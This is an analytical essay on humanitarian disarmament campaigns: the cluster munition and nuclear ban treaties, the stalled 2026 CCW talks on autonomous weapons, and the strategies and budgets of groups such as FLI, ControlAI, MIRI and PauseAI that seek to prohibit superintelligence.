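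Members and non-members differ more in their use of cluster munitions than in their use of mines. Researchers have found no case of a member using cluster munitions since the ban took effect. Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine used them in 2025, and none had signed the ban, according to B.T.'s *Flere end 1000 er blevet dræbt eller såret af klyngebomber i 2025* (2026). The weapons killed or injured at least 1,063 people that year, most of them in Ukraine. Civilians made up 87 per cent of the victims, and about two fifths were children. The total was higher in only two other years since counting began in 2010, with the highest, 1,172, in 2022.

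The cluster munitions ban may have restrained its members, or it may have attracted only countries that did not expect to need the weapon. Lithuania left that ban in March 2025 and the mine ban later, both because it feared Russia. Its case hints at the second explanation, since it left the cluster munitions ban once it expected that it might need the weapon.

Textron, the last company making cluster munitions in the United States, provides clearer evidence of influence on a non-member. In August 2016 it told investors that it would stop making them because orders had fallen and the political climate made it hard to get approval for sales abroad. A company has little reason to mislead its shareholders about why it is closing a product line. The climate had several causes, though. The ban had made the weapon controversial, but the White House blocked sales to Saudi Arabia only after reports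 of civilian deaths in the war in Yemen, a few months before Textron's announcement. The United States kept its existing stocks and began sending them to Ukraine in July 2023.

### Nuclear arsenals since 2017

The TPNW had 75 parties and another 26 signatories when its first review conference opened on 30 November 2026, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). None of these states had warheads to give up, so the test of the treaty is whether states outside it have behaved differently since it was adopted.

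The global total of nuclear warheads has fallen from just under 15,000 in early 2017 to a little over 12,000, mostly because the United States and Russia have been slowly dismantling warheads that their armed forces had already retired. The number available for military use has recently risen slightly. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that China had about 270 warheads in 2017 and about 600 by the beginning of 2025. The president of the UN General Assembly told the review conference that the global total would probably start to grow soon.

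Spending on nuclear weapons has also risen, from about $73 billion in 2019, the first year ICAN estimated it, to just over $100 billion in 2024, by ICAN's estimates. Adjusted for American inflation, the increase is about 12 per cent.

Meanwhile, New START, the treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each, expired in February 2026 without a successor. For the first time since 1972, no binding agreement limits the two largest arsenals. The last three reviews of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement.

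Blaming the ban for any of this would be unfair. Russia's war in Ukraine, China's build-up and the collapse of trust between Washington and Moscow are enough to explain it, and New START could have expired in the same way if nobody had ever proposed a ban. But supporters would need some sign of restraint to argue that things would be worse without the ban, and there is none in the size or makeup of the arsenals.

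Observers sympathetic to the TPNW also acknowledge the treaty's limits. The Arms Control Association's *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), a statement to the review conference, credits the treaty with reinforcing norms against nuclear threats, use and testing, but says it "has not put adequate pressure on the nuclear weapon states" to disarm. The statement asks members to press the United States, Russia and China for negotiated limits. ICAN's *TPNW First Review Conference* calls the risk of nuclear use "arguably the highest" since the end of the Second World War.

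### The first review conference

The most practical result of the conference, which closed on 4 December 2026, was an agreement on helping people harmed by nuclear explosions. The treaty obliges members to help such people under their jurisdiction and to clean up contaminated land. Arete News reports that members decided to set up an international mechanism for this but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it.

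Karina Lester, an Aboriginal woman from South Australia, told Democracy Now! (*100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty*, 2026) that British nuclear tests in 1953 had blinded her father and that her people were still feeling the effects. Neither Britain nor Australia is a party to the TPNW. The states that carried out the tests therefore have no duty under the treaty to pay for the damage, and few of its members are rich countries that could pay instead.

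Donors have made a large difference to the mine ban, giving $761 million internationally for mine clearance and related work in 2024. The United States, Germany and the European Union gave the most, although the United States never joined the ban. Only 5 per cent of the money was set aside for victims. A nuclear trust fund would start without the United States, and it would raise money for victims, a cause that donors have neglected even when they were generous.

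*1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* reports that the conference's declaration also promised "dialogue with states both party and not party to the treaty". The trend in contact with American allies has not been encouraging. Germany and Norway sent observers to the members' first two meetings, in 2022 and 2023, but stayed away from the third, in March 2025. They had never come close to joining the treaty, but attending had at least obliged them to explain their position to critics.

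### Whether divestment raised anyone's costs

Campaigners hope to influence nuclear-armed states through the companies that build their weapons. PAX and ICAN's Don't Bank on the Bomb reports list the banks, insurers and pension funds that finance those companies. The reports' count of institutions with substantial investments fell by almost a quarter, from 338 in 2021 to 306 in 2022, 287 in early 2024 and 260 in early 2025.

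Some of the decisions behind these numbers do seem connected to the treaty. In January 2018, six months after governments adopted it, the large Dutch pension fund ABP said it would sell its shares in producers of nuclear weapons, explaining that society had changed, including at the international level. Other investors acted long before the treaty. Norway's government pension fund excluded Boeing, Northrop Grumman and other producers in early 2006, before ICAN existed. A list of investors that avoid nuclear weapons therefore overstates what the TPNW achieved unless it leaves out those that decided earlier.

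Although the number of investors on the list fell, their total holdings in the companies' shares and bonds rose from $477 billion in the 2024 report to $514 billion a year later. This was largely because arms companies became more valuable as governments bought more weapons. Many of these companies also make aircraft, missiles or satellites, so most of the money on the list has little to do with nuclear warheads.

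Divestment withholds money from a company directly when a bank refuses it a loan, but not when a fund sells its shares, because another investor buys them. The sale hurts the company only if so many investors refuse to own the shares that the price falls and stays low, which makes it more expensive to raise new capital. The economists Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen modelled this for ethical investors in general and found that they own too small a part of the market to change companies' decisions, since others will buy the shares at a very slight discount.

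Nuclear weapons producers are particularly well protected from divestment. Their customers are governments, which need the weapons and often reimburse a contractor's costs. If a boycott made borrowing more expensive, taxpayers might pay the difference. To show that divestment had worked, a researcher would have to compare the borrowing costs of nuclear producers with those of similar arms companies that do no nuclear work, before and after 2017. Don't Bank on the Bomb counts the investors that sold but doesn't measure how much the sales cost the companies.

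Companies may still dislike the publicity, as Singapore Technologies Engineering and Textron perhaps did. Both firms, however, gave up only a small part of their business. The American and British governments would not let their only suppliers of missiles or submarine reactors stop making them so easily.

### What survey experiments found

Public opinion is a second indirect route, at least in democracies. The political scientists Stephen Herzog, Jonathon Baron and Rebecca Davis Gibbons tested how firm support for the ban is in Japan and the United States. In each country, they randomly assigned people to groups. One group answered a question about the treaty without reading any argument against it, while the others first read the kind of message that opponents use. Because the assignment was random, a difference between the groups' answers shows the effect of the message.

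The researchers surveyed 1,333 people in Japan. When given no counterargument, about 75 per cent wanted Japan to join the treaty, fewer than 18 per cent were against, and the rest were undecided. Support was high in all parts of the population. It fell when the researchers presented the government's policy arguments, and also when they applied social pressure by telling people what others thought. Even so, they doubted that the government could reduce support enough to stop the treaty from being a political problem.

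The American sample had about 1,200 people. Roughly two thirds supported the treaty at the outset, even though their government was trying to discredit it. Here too, support fell when people read official objections or heard that others were opposed. An American government could therefore use both to turn the public against the ban. Few Americans had probably thought about the treaty before the survey, and people give up new opinions more easily than old ones.

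These experiments measure how arguments affect support for the treaty. They cannot show how the treaty itself affected support for nuclear weapons, because researchers could not assign a treaty to some countries and none to others. The Japanese may have favoured a ban just as strongly in 2007, given the atomic bombings of 1945. Popular support can achieve little by itself, because governments can ignore a majority on an issue that few people vote on. Three quarters of the Japanese public wanted their country to join the treaty, but it has not joined.

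### How long stigma should take

ICAN responds to the disappointing numbers by saying that it never expected the nuclear-armed states to move first. Fihn said in 2018 that the way forward might be "not to wait for the worst states to start leading" and to have the others clearly reject the weapons. On this view, stigma builds over decades, and a treaty that took effect in 2021 has had little time to create it. The argument is reasonable, since five years would also have been too soon to judge the campaign against slavery.

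Government statements also provide some early evidence for it. In June 2022 the members of the TPNW declared that any threat to use nuclear weapons violates international law. That November the leaders of the G20, which includes six nuclear-armed states, called the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". ICAN sees its own influence in that wording. But China and India had their own reasons to warn Russia against using nuclear weapons, and would probably have wanted something similar without the TPNW.

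The mine ban suggests that stigma should have visible effects sooner than this argument implies. Nine years after its adoption, the mine ban had more than 150 parties, exports had nearly stopped, and most producers had stopped making mines. Nine years after the TPNW's adoption, it has half as many parties and no comparable visible effect outside its membership. Nuclear weapons matter far more to their owners than mines do, so slower progress is to be expected. But the mine ban also shows that time does not always help, since five members decided to leave 27 years after its adoption despite the stigma.

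A claim that stigma works over decades is useful only if it predicts what should happen along the way. If stigma is growing, umbrella states should change policy before the nuclear-armed states do, since they have less to give up and their voters are more sympathetic. By about 2037, twenty years after the treaty was adopted, at least one should have joined it or sent home the American weapons on its soil. Officials should become more reluctant to praise deterrence in public, and countries with strong campaigns should change more than similar countries without them. If none of this has happened by then, and more governments are asking for nuclear protection than in 2017, it would be hard to argue that the stigma is just slow to take effect.

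Some governments have instead increased their reliance on nuclear weapons. Belarus agreed to host Russian nuclear weapons in 2023, and Britain decided in 2025 to buy aircraft that can carry American ones. Finland and Sweden, which never joined the nuclear ban treaty, are now in NATO and under its nuclear umbrella.

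## The campaign against autonomous weapons

Veterans of the landmine and cluster munition campaigns began applying their method to artificial intelligence four years before governments adopted the TPNW. They launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now called Stop Killer Robots, in London on 23 April 2013. The robotics site Robohub described it as a coalition of more than twenty organisations in ten countries. The campaign wanted to ban the development, production and use of weapons that could find and attack people on their own. Thirteen years later, governments have still not agreed to negotiate a treaty.

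### What the coalition wants

Mary Wareham, who had worked on the landmine ban in the 1990s, coordinated the campaign from Human Rights Watch. The organisation's *Growing International Movement Against Killer Robots* (2017) described the campaign as a parallel effort to ICAN and called autonomous weapons the "number one future threat to civilians". By May 2020 the coalition had 160 member organisations in 66 countries. It now has its own executive director, Nicole van Rooijen. The Future of Life Institute, which later published the Statement on Superintelligence, has supported the campaign's goals from outside the coalition.

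An autonomous weapon picks its own targets, so even an advanced drone does not count as one if a pilot chooses what it hits. Israel's Harpy counts because it circles over an area until it detects a radar and then dives onto it. Some missile defences have also worked without human intervention for decades. The proposed ban was therefore never purely pre-emptive. Campaigners mostly wanted to stop armies from using against people a technique they already used against radars and missiles.

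The campaign first asked, in 2013, for a ban on a type of weapon. It now wants "new international law to ensure human control over force", as Stop Killer Robots puts it in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Such a treaty would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody can meaningfully control or that target people, and would regulate the rest, for example by limiting where and for how long they operate.

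### Researchers and employees

Academics raised the issue before the disarmament groups did. Some of them formed the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009, well before Human Rights Watch adopted the cause. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter warning of a "military AI arms race", which more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers signed, according to *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* (Sauer 2016). Two years later Stuart Russell advised on *Slaughterbots*, a widely watched short film in which tiny drones hunt down students and politicians. Campaigners against autonomous weapons had to imagine the victims, whereas ICAN could bring survivors of Hiroshima to a conference.

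Researchers also pressured particular institutions. In April 2018 more than fifty of them announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university that had opened a laboratory with an arms company. They called it off within days, after the university's president promised not to develop autonomous weapons that lacked meaningful human control. The same spring, several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out work on weapons.

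These results came faster than any the campaign had won from a government, but they were also easier to reverse. The Pentagon continued Project Maven with other contractors, and in February 2025 Google dropped its promise on weapons. A university or company may give way because it needs the goodwill of people who could work elsewhere, but its promise does not bind its competitors and lasts only as long as its managers want it to.

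### The talks in Geneva

The campaign took its demand to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members had already failed to ban landmines and cluster munitions. The CCW is a 1980 framework agreement that now has 128 member states, which can add protocols on particular weapons. They decide by consensus and last agreed on a new protocol in 2003.

States held informal meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016 and then handed the subject to a group of governmental experts, whose task for years was only to discuss and report. Wareham (2018) observed that the United States, China, Israel, Russia, South Korea and Britain were still investing in weapons with growing autonomy. By early 2020 only thirty states supported a ban, and Austria was the only European Union member among them.

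In 2023 Austria and other supporters took the issue to the UN General Assembly, as supporters of a nuclear ban had done. The table shows the votes in its First Committee.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Against | For |
| November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Against | For |
| November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against | Against |
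| October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against | Against |

The first resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and the second arranged consultations in New York. The 2026 resolution asked the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Belarus, Israel and North Korea joined Russia and the United States in voting against it. Magnus Løvold was once ICAN's project manager and now writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that Beatrice Fihn founded, so he reports on these talks as a supporter of a treaty.

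The large majorities overstate support for a treaty, because an "instrument" could also be a set of voluntary guidelines, which Russia and the United States say they prefer. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's own count from November 2026, which is 65 fewer than the number of states that voted for the resolution three weeks earlier.

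Opinion polls should be read with similar caution. Løvold cites one from October 2026 in which 94 per cent of British respondents supported a treaty to control AI weapons. The Future of Life Institute was behind the poll, and support could fall once people hear their government's objections, as it did in the experiments on the nuclear ban.

In July 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes 2026 as his deadline for launching negotiations, a much easier goal that governments also missed.

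### The Review Conference of November 2026

Supporters of a treaty had made some progress before the CCW's five-yearly review conference. In September, nearly 130 countries had agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) presents this as a first step towards treaty talks. In October, seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower schedule of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. The campaign wanted a one-year deadline and urged states to reject any mandate that did not aim at a protocol.

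The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia immediately blocked the agenda in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak. In *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, says that governments never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and spent the whole week in informal talks.

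*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal to negotiate a protocol weakened over a week. A clear majority backed it early in the week. By Thursday evening all its operative parts were in square brackets, which mark text that diplomats have not agreed on. On Friday afternoon the proposal was for a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain. That night the majority offered an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning it offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which no longer promised a treaty.

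Russia reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed. Governments agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028, which means any one of them can still block it. They did not settle whether the instrument would be legally binding.

Løvold blames both Russia and the United States in his headline. He describes both countries weakening the text during the week, but only Russia refusing the word "negotiate" in the last hours. The United States might have accepted the stronger wording, or it may have been content to let Russia object on its behalf. It is hard for outsiders to tell which, because under consensus rules a state that dislikes a proposal can stay quiet as long as another is willing to block it.

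Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though she allowed that the glass might be half empty. KSL's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that Fihn told the Associated Press governments were "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Fihn's description fits the text better, because after more than a decade of discussion the members had committed to producing something by 2028 without deciding what it would be.

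### Why the landmine strategy fits badly

The German political scientists Rosert and Sauer had warned years earlier that the campaign relied too much on its predecessors' methods. One of its main arguments, borrowed from the landmine campaign, was that autonomous weapons are indiscriminate because a machine cannot tell a soldier from a civilian. Their paper *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* objects that, by that reasoning, the weapons would become acceptable as soon as machines could tell the difference. A landmine will never be able to do so, but software improves, and a government could eventually claim that its machines made fewer mistakes than its soldiers.

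Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer also think that autonomous weapons are unusually hard to define. Autonomy is a function that an army can add to almost any weapon and switch on for some tasks and off for others. An autonomous drone can look the same as a remotely piloted one. Campaigners discredit a weapon by clearly distinguishing it from others, but autonomous weapons are not a distinct class of object.

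The harms of autonomous weapons are also hard to show. Landmines tear off limbs, and the campaign against them had photographs and hospital records. Autonomous weapons cause no characteristic injury, and in 2020 there were no pictures of victims. The phrase "killer robots" interested the press, but it also made the problem sound like science fiction, which helped governments argue that talks were premature.

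Finally, armies have strong reasons to want these weapons. The weapons need fewer people to operate them, react faster than a human operator, and can keep fighting when an enemy jams the radio link to the pilot. Landmines were easier to give up because studies had found that they made little difference to the outcome of wars, and nobody has shown anything similar for autonomous weapons.

Rosert and Sauer recommend arguing mainly that letting a machine decide to kill someone violates human dignity, even if the machine chooses its targets accurately. They would also replace the ban on a category of weapon with a duty to keep humans in control, because that duty applies whatever the weapon looks like.

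The campaign has moved a long way in this direction. Its demand for human control over force avoids much of the problem of sorting weapons into types, and it now emphasises "digital dehumanisation", its term for the harm of reducing people to data. Governments agreed on a definition in September 2026, which suggests that the problem of definition was solvable. However, Løvold considers the expert report heavily watered down, and states accept a definition more easily when no obligations depend on it.

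The complaint that the harm is hypothetical is now somewhat weaker. According to KSL, activists say that drones able to strike targets independently have already been used in a few places, though no army has yet deployed them widely. Deen's article discusses autonomous weapons alongside the drones killing civilians in Ukraine and Sudan, most of which probably have a human pilot. That association makes the campaign seem more urgent, but a government can reply that a treaty on autonomy would not have stopped those attacks.

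Actual use of the weapons also makes the last difficulty worse. Deen quotes the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, calling drones "the biggest battlefield innovation in a generation". A campaign that waits for victims will have better evidence, but by then armies will have built their tactics around the weapon. Campaigners usually answer that a treaty can restrain great powers that do not join it. But the landmine ban restrained such powers least where their armies thought they needed mines, and armies seem likely to need autonomous weapons more than they needed mines.

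### The ban on blinding lasers

One pre-emptive ban did succeed in the CCW. In October 1995 its members adopted by consensus a protocol against lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had brought them into regular use. The United States and Russia took part.

Sweden and Switzerland decided in 1986 to pursue a ban on blinding laser weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross took up the issue in 1989 and held four expert meetings over the next two years on its technical, medical, psychological and legal aspects. It tried to persuade governments rather than shame them in public. Human Rights Watch later presented blinding as a human rights issue. The United States at first opposed a ban, then adopted its own policy against using the weapons and became a leading supporter of the ban.

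Blinding lasers were an easier subject than autonomy in almost every way. Everyone can imagine going blind, and doctors could explain that a laser burn to the retina is usually beyond repair. Campaigners therefore did not need existing victims to make the case against the new weapon. Governments could also identify the prohibited weapon by what it was designed to do.

Above all, armies gave up very little. The protocol on blinding lasers let them keep the lasers they wanted for measuring distances, guiding bombs and disabling an enemy's optical equipment. France and Germany had wanted to prohibit blinding as a method of warfare, but Britain and the United States succeeded in limiting the protocol to weapons designed to blind permanently, so that accidental injuries would not count. It prohibits using or transferring these weapons, but not making or owning them.

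The laser ban shows that governments can prohibit a weapon before it has injured many people, even in a forum that requires consensus. But it is a weak precedent for a rule that would require armies to give up something they value. The nearest equivalent for autonomous weapons would be a narrow ban on a use that few generals value. Russia and the United States might accept that more readily than a general duty of human control, but it would leave out most of what the campaign wants.

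### The lessons of the TPNW

Soon after governments adopted the TPNW, Mines Action Canada, which campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, drew six lessons from the treaty for that campaign.

The first lesson was that weapons are much easier to prohibit before anyone uses them. Mines Action Canada supports this by noting that nearly 72 years passed between Hiroshima and the treaty banning nuclear weapons, and concludes that governments should have banned them in 1945. The delay shows how hard a late ban is, but not that an early one would have been easy. As the same article mentions, the UN's first resolution, in 1946, favoured nuclear disarmament, and it failed even though the world had only a handful of bombs. The ban on blinding lasers is better evidence for the lesson. Governments have not acted on it for autonomous weapons, which have already been used, with no treaty prohibiting them.

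Campaigners have followed the advice to discuss humanitarian harm, law and morality even when others want to talk about military security. In April 2024, 144 states attended a conference on autonomous weapons that Austria hosted in Vienna, much as it had hosted one on nuclear weapons ten years earlier. A related lesson was that people who call themselves realists about security are also acting on values. That may help a campaigner in a debate, but it is unclear how a campaign would act on it.

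Mines Action Canada also told governments to listen to scientists. Thousands of AI researchers have spoken out, while most disarmament campaigns have not had such support from the people who build the technology. Governments have heard from these researchers many times and invited some to speak, but the five that voted no in October were not persuaded. Another lesson is that a treaty can influence states outside it by building a norm, but this has not been tested for autonomous weapons because there is no treaty.

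The last lesson concerned who gets to decide. Mines Action Canada thought it colonial to assume that only the security worries of powerful states count, and wanted meetings that no state could block, like those that produced the TPNW. This is the lesson that treaty supporters most clearly failed to follow. They won four large majorities in the General Assembly, but in 2026 they used the fourth to ask the CCW to negotiate, which returned the question to the one forum where Russia could stop it.

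They had some reason to, because the countries that build autonomous weapons attend the CCW, and a treaty without them might restrain only armies that don't have such weapons. In 2020, Rosert and Sauer advised against leaving the CCW because the campaign had too few supporters and no government willing to lead. They suggested that members could vote instead, since the convention does not strictly require consensus. That looks less practical after a conference at which Russia blocked the adoption of an agenda.

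Conditions for moving the issue out of the CCW have improved. When Norway did this with cluster munitions in 2006, only 25 states had backed a declaration on them. About four times as many now support a treaty on autonomous weapons. Seven governments from several regions are working together, and Norway, which was fairly quiet in 2020, called in October 2026 for a mandate to negotiate "prohibitions and regulations".

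Rauf expects the decision to depend on whether the next two years of talks produce anything and, if they do not, on whether the majority has the will to act. The new mandate makes it easier to postpone the decision, because a government reluctant to offend Washington can say until the end of 2028 that it is waiting for the CCW to finish.

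## The campaigns to prohibit superintelligence

Several organisations campaign separately against superintelligence, with different demands and very unequal budgets, and no single coalition leads them as ICAN led the campaign for a nuclear ban. The richest spent $46 million in 2025, while another has set up groups in more than fifteen countries on less than $600,000 in three years. Some brief members of parliament in private, while others march past the offices of AI companies or block the doors.

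### Pauses, prohibitions and red lines

The campaigns' demands differ in what they would stop and for how long. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. It drew more than 33,000 signatures, according to Longterm Wiki, but the laboratories did not pause. The conditional prohibition in the institute's 2025 Statement has no time limit but would cover only superintelligence.

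PauseAI, a federation of volunteer groups, wants a pause on all advanced general-purpose AI. According to da Rui and Fournes in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, the group hopes for a global moratorium on training the most capable systems, with verification and a permanent body to enforce it. This would affect companies sooner than a ban on superintelligence alone, because it would stop them from training their next model. Under the narrower ban, they could continue until somebody decided they were getting too close to superintelligence.

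A red line forbids a particular use of AI, such as letting it launch nuclear weapons, or a particular behaviour, such as copying itself without permission. In September 2025 the journalist and Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations. It asks governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026 and to enforce them. Three research and policy centres, including the French AI safety centre CeSIA, organised the call, and more than 200 prominent people signed it at the start. The call gives examples but leaves governments to choose the lines, so they could meet its demand and still let companies build more capable systems. A strict line against AI that improves itself would come closer to a ban on superintelligence, because several companies expect to reach superintelligence that way.

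The table also includes ControlAI, a London-based group that lobbies legislators; the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley; and Stop AI, a small protest group in the San Francisco area.

| Who asks | What would stop | When it could start again |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2023 letter | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | After at least six months |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 Statement | Development of superintelligence | Once scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it |
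| ControlAI | Development of superintelligence by anyone | No condition stated |
| MIRI | Frontier AI development worldwide | Only if it becomes possible to do it safely |
| PauseAI | Training of the most capable general-purpose systems | Once developers know how to keep superintelligence under control |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Uses and behaviours that governments agree to forbid | No end intended |
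| Stop AI | Development of superintelligence | Never |

### The Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute worked on nuclear weapons before it asked for any limit on AI systems themselves. In 2016 its co-founder, the physicist Max Tegmark, was involved in a campaign that led the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, to vote to keep the city's pension money out of nuclear weapons companies. The next year the institute collected signatures from more than 3,000 scientists supporting the nuclear ban negotiations. In the institute's *ICAN Wins Nobel Peace Prize* (2017), Tegmark called it an honour to have collaborated with ICAN. Anthony Aguirre, who now runs the institute, said Fihn's work showed that a committed group of people "can actually succeed".

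The Future of Life Institute has recently brought together people who agree on little else. In late January 2026 it gathered unions, faith groups, conservative media figures and progressive organisations in New Orleans, where they ratified *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). One of the declaration's 33 principles repeats the Statement's conditional prohibition of superintelligence. Others reject legal personhood for AI, require chatbots to identify themselves, and make executives criminally liable for some kinds of harm. The declaration also sets red lines against systems that can copy themselves, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction.

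*This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) lists Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Susan Rice, the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders among the declaration's endorsers. With supporters like these, neither American party can easily dismiss the declaration as the other side's cause. The institute also launched Protect What's Human, an advertising campaign of up to $8 million that began in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina.

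On 15 September 2026 several hundred people came to the institute's Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) describes the aim as getting Congress to move faster. The two main speakers wanted different things. *“Hit the brakes”: Sanders and Bannon unite on AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senator Sanders wanted President Trump to negotiate a treaty with China's Xi Jinping that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Bannon thought Congress was too slow, wanted executive action, and said the United States must cut China off from American chips. A government might use access to chips as leverage in treaty talks, but it could also cut China off to win the race that Sanders wants to end.

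The Future of Life Institute has far more money than ICAN. Its *Financial Statements* for 2025 show spending of $46.2 million, including $26.7 million in grants to other charities and $5.8 million on marketing and communications. Even without the grants, the institute spent about seven times as much as ICAN. One donor, evidently the Lightcone Foundation, supplied 99 per cent of the institute's income. The foundation is a related organisation whose board includes the institute's executive director.

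The money seems to come from a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. Longterm Wiki values the gift at $665.8 million. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Finances*, part of it serves as an endowment and Buterin has no say in decisions. The institute accepts no money from governments or AI companies. The endowment makes it much more financially secure than ICAN was when Norway stopped funding it. But the institute's income is a poor measure of how many people support its work, because it does not need to ask them for money.

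### Briefing legislators one at a time

ControlAI's main method is to meet politicians individually and explain why superintelligence could kill everyone. On its campaign page, it calls for preventing the creation of superintelligence "by anyone, anywhere". Not all its supporters go that far. Aguirre, in an endorsement on the same page, keeps to the Statement's conditions.

ControlAI (2026) reports that by March 2026 its staff had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 congressional offices in the United States. It had only one employee in Canada and one in Germany. The Canadian lead, a former AI safety scientist who writes as Ishual, began in July 2025 with no team. In *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, Ishual (2026) reports giving more than 200 briefings since then to over 135 members of the Canadian parliament, nearly a third of its members. Each politician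 got at least half an hour.

ControlAI also asks politicians to support a public statement. Politicians who privately agree may keep quiet for fear of looking foolish, and each new name on the list reduces that fear for the next person. ICAN's pledge for members of parliament works similarly, although ICAN mostly relies on local partners to approach them. ControlAI sends its own staff, which makes the message more consistent but limits it to as many meetings as a few people can manage.

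More staff would cost much more money. ControlAI says it needs $50 million a year, according to PulseAugur's *ControlAI seeks $50M yearly budget to ban superintelligent AI development*. That is slightly more than the Future of Life Institute spent in 2025, including grants.

Eliezer Yudkowsky started MIRI in 2000, under another name, to build a beneficial superintelligence. It then spent years on the mathematics of making such a system safe, concluded that this research was too slow, and turned to public communication and policy. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI said its objective was to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. In 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made the case for a shutdown to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

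MIRI thinks governments will stop the race if their leaders understand that the winner will die along with everyone else. It therefore puts most of its effort into explaining the danger and working out what an agreement would contain. At the end of 2025 it opened its first public fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. One of its long-standing donors is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who sits on the board of the Future of Life Institute.

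### PauseAI and the missing voters

PauseAI thinks that briefings fail when politicians have no reason to act on them. At its conference in the European Parliament in February 2026, the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with its position but asked for more public support. Da Rui and Fournes consider this typical. A politician who hears a good case from an expert but nothing from voters will set it aside and return to the subjects that voters write about. PauseAI therefore wants to get voters to raise the issue with politicians.

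They think a pause needs five things, and that PauseAI can supply three of them.

| Condition for a pause | Who should supply it |
|---|---|
| Public support so visible that signing a treaty pays off politically | PauseAI |
| Agreement among experts and other influential people that pausing is responsible | Mostly policy groups and experts |
| Political will in several major powers, so that staying out is unattractive | PauseAI |
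| A technical and legal framework ready to use | Mostly policy groups and experts |
| An organisation able to turn a sudden event into political action | PauseAI |

The condition about sudden events explains the hurry. Da Rui and Fournes expect some shock to make the public care about AI briefly, and think only an existing movement could use that attention. PauseAI has built a rapid-response system for this purpose and first used it when Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos.

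Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in 2023 on the chat platform Discord. Maxime Fournes, who had worked in machine learning for about ten years, now leads it. PauseAI has more than fifteen national groups, and around two hundred people a month apply to volunteer. The French chapter has over a hundred paying members and its own paid staff. Volunteers can use a tool to send a politician a personalised email in under a minute. Politicians mostly take these emails as a sign of how many voters care, so the writing does not need to be eloquent.

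The organisers try to train people who will then train others. They rely on research about movements, including the sociologist Doug McAdam's 1986 study of Freedom Summer, a dangerous civil rights campaign in Mississippi. All the applicants believed in the cause, and those who went differed from those who dropped out mainly in having friends who were also going and some experience of organising. PauseAI concludes that advertising will not produce committed activists, but that local groups might.

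Volunteers seem to need the help. One in Australia spent about six hours on a first email to a politician and left the resulting meeting confused, after a staff member claimed that no voter had ever mentioned AI. The chapter now shares sample emails, and an experienced volunteer can accompany a newcomer to a first meeting.

All this has cost less than $600,000 since 2023, about what the Future of Life Institute spends in five days. In mid-2026 PauseAI had enough money to last until October. It said it needed $300,000 a year to survive and about $1 million to grow as planned. Fournes was more than 80 per cent confident that with ten times its resources PauseAI could build a large and effective movement in under two years. That estimate comes from an appeal for funds and rests on PauseAI's own judgement of its record. Most of that record consists of activities, such as emails sent and events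 held, and it is much harder to know whether any of them changed a politician's mind.

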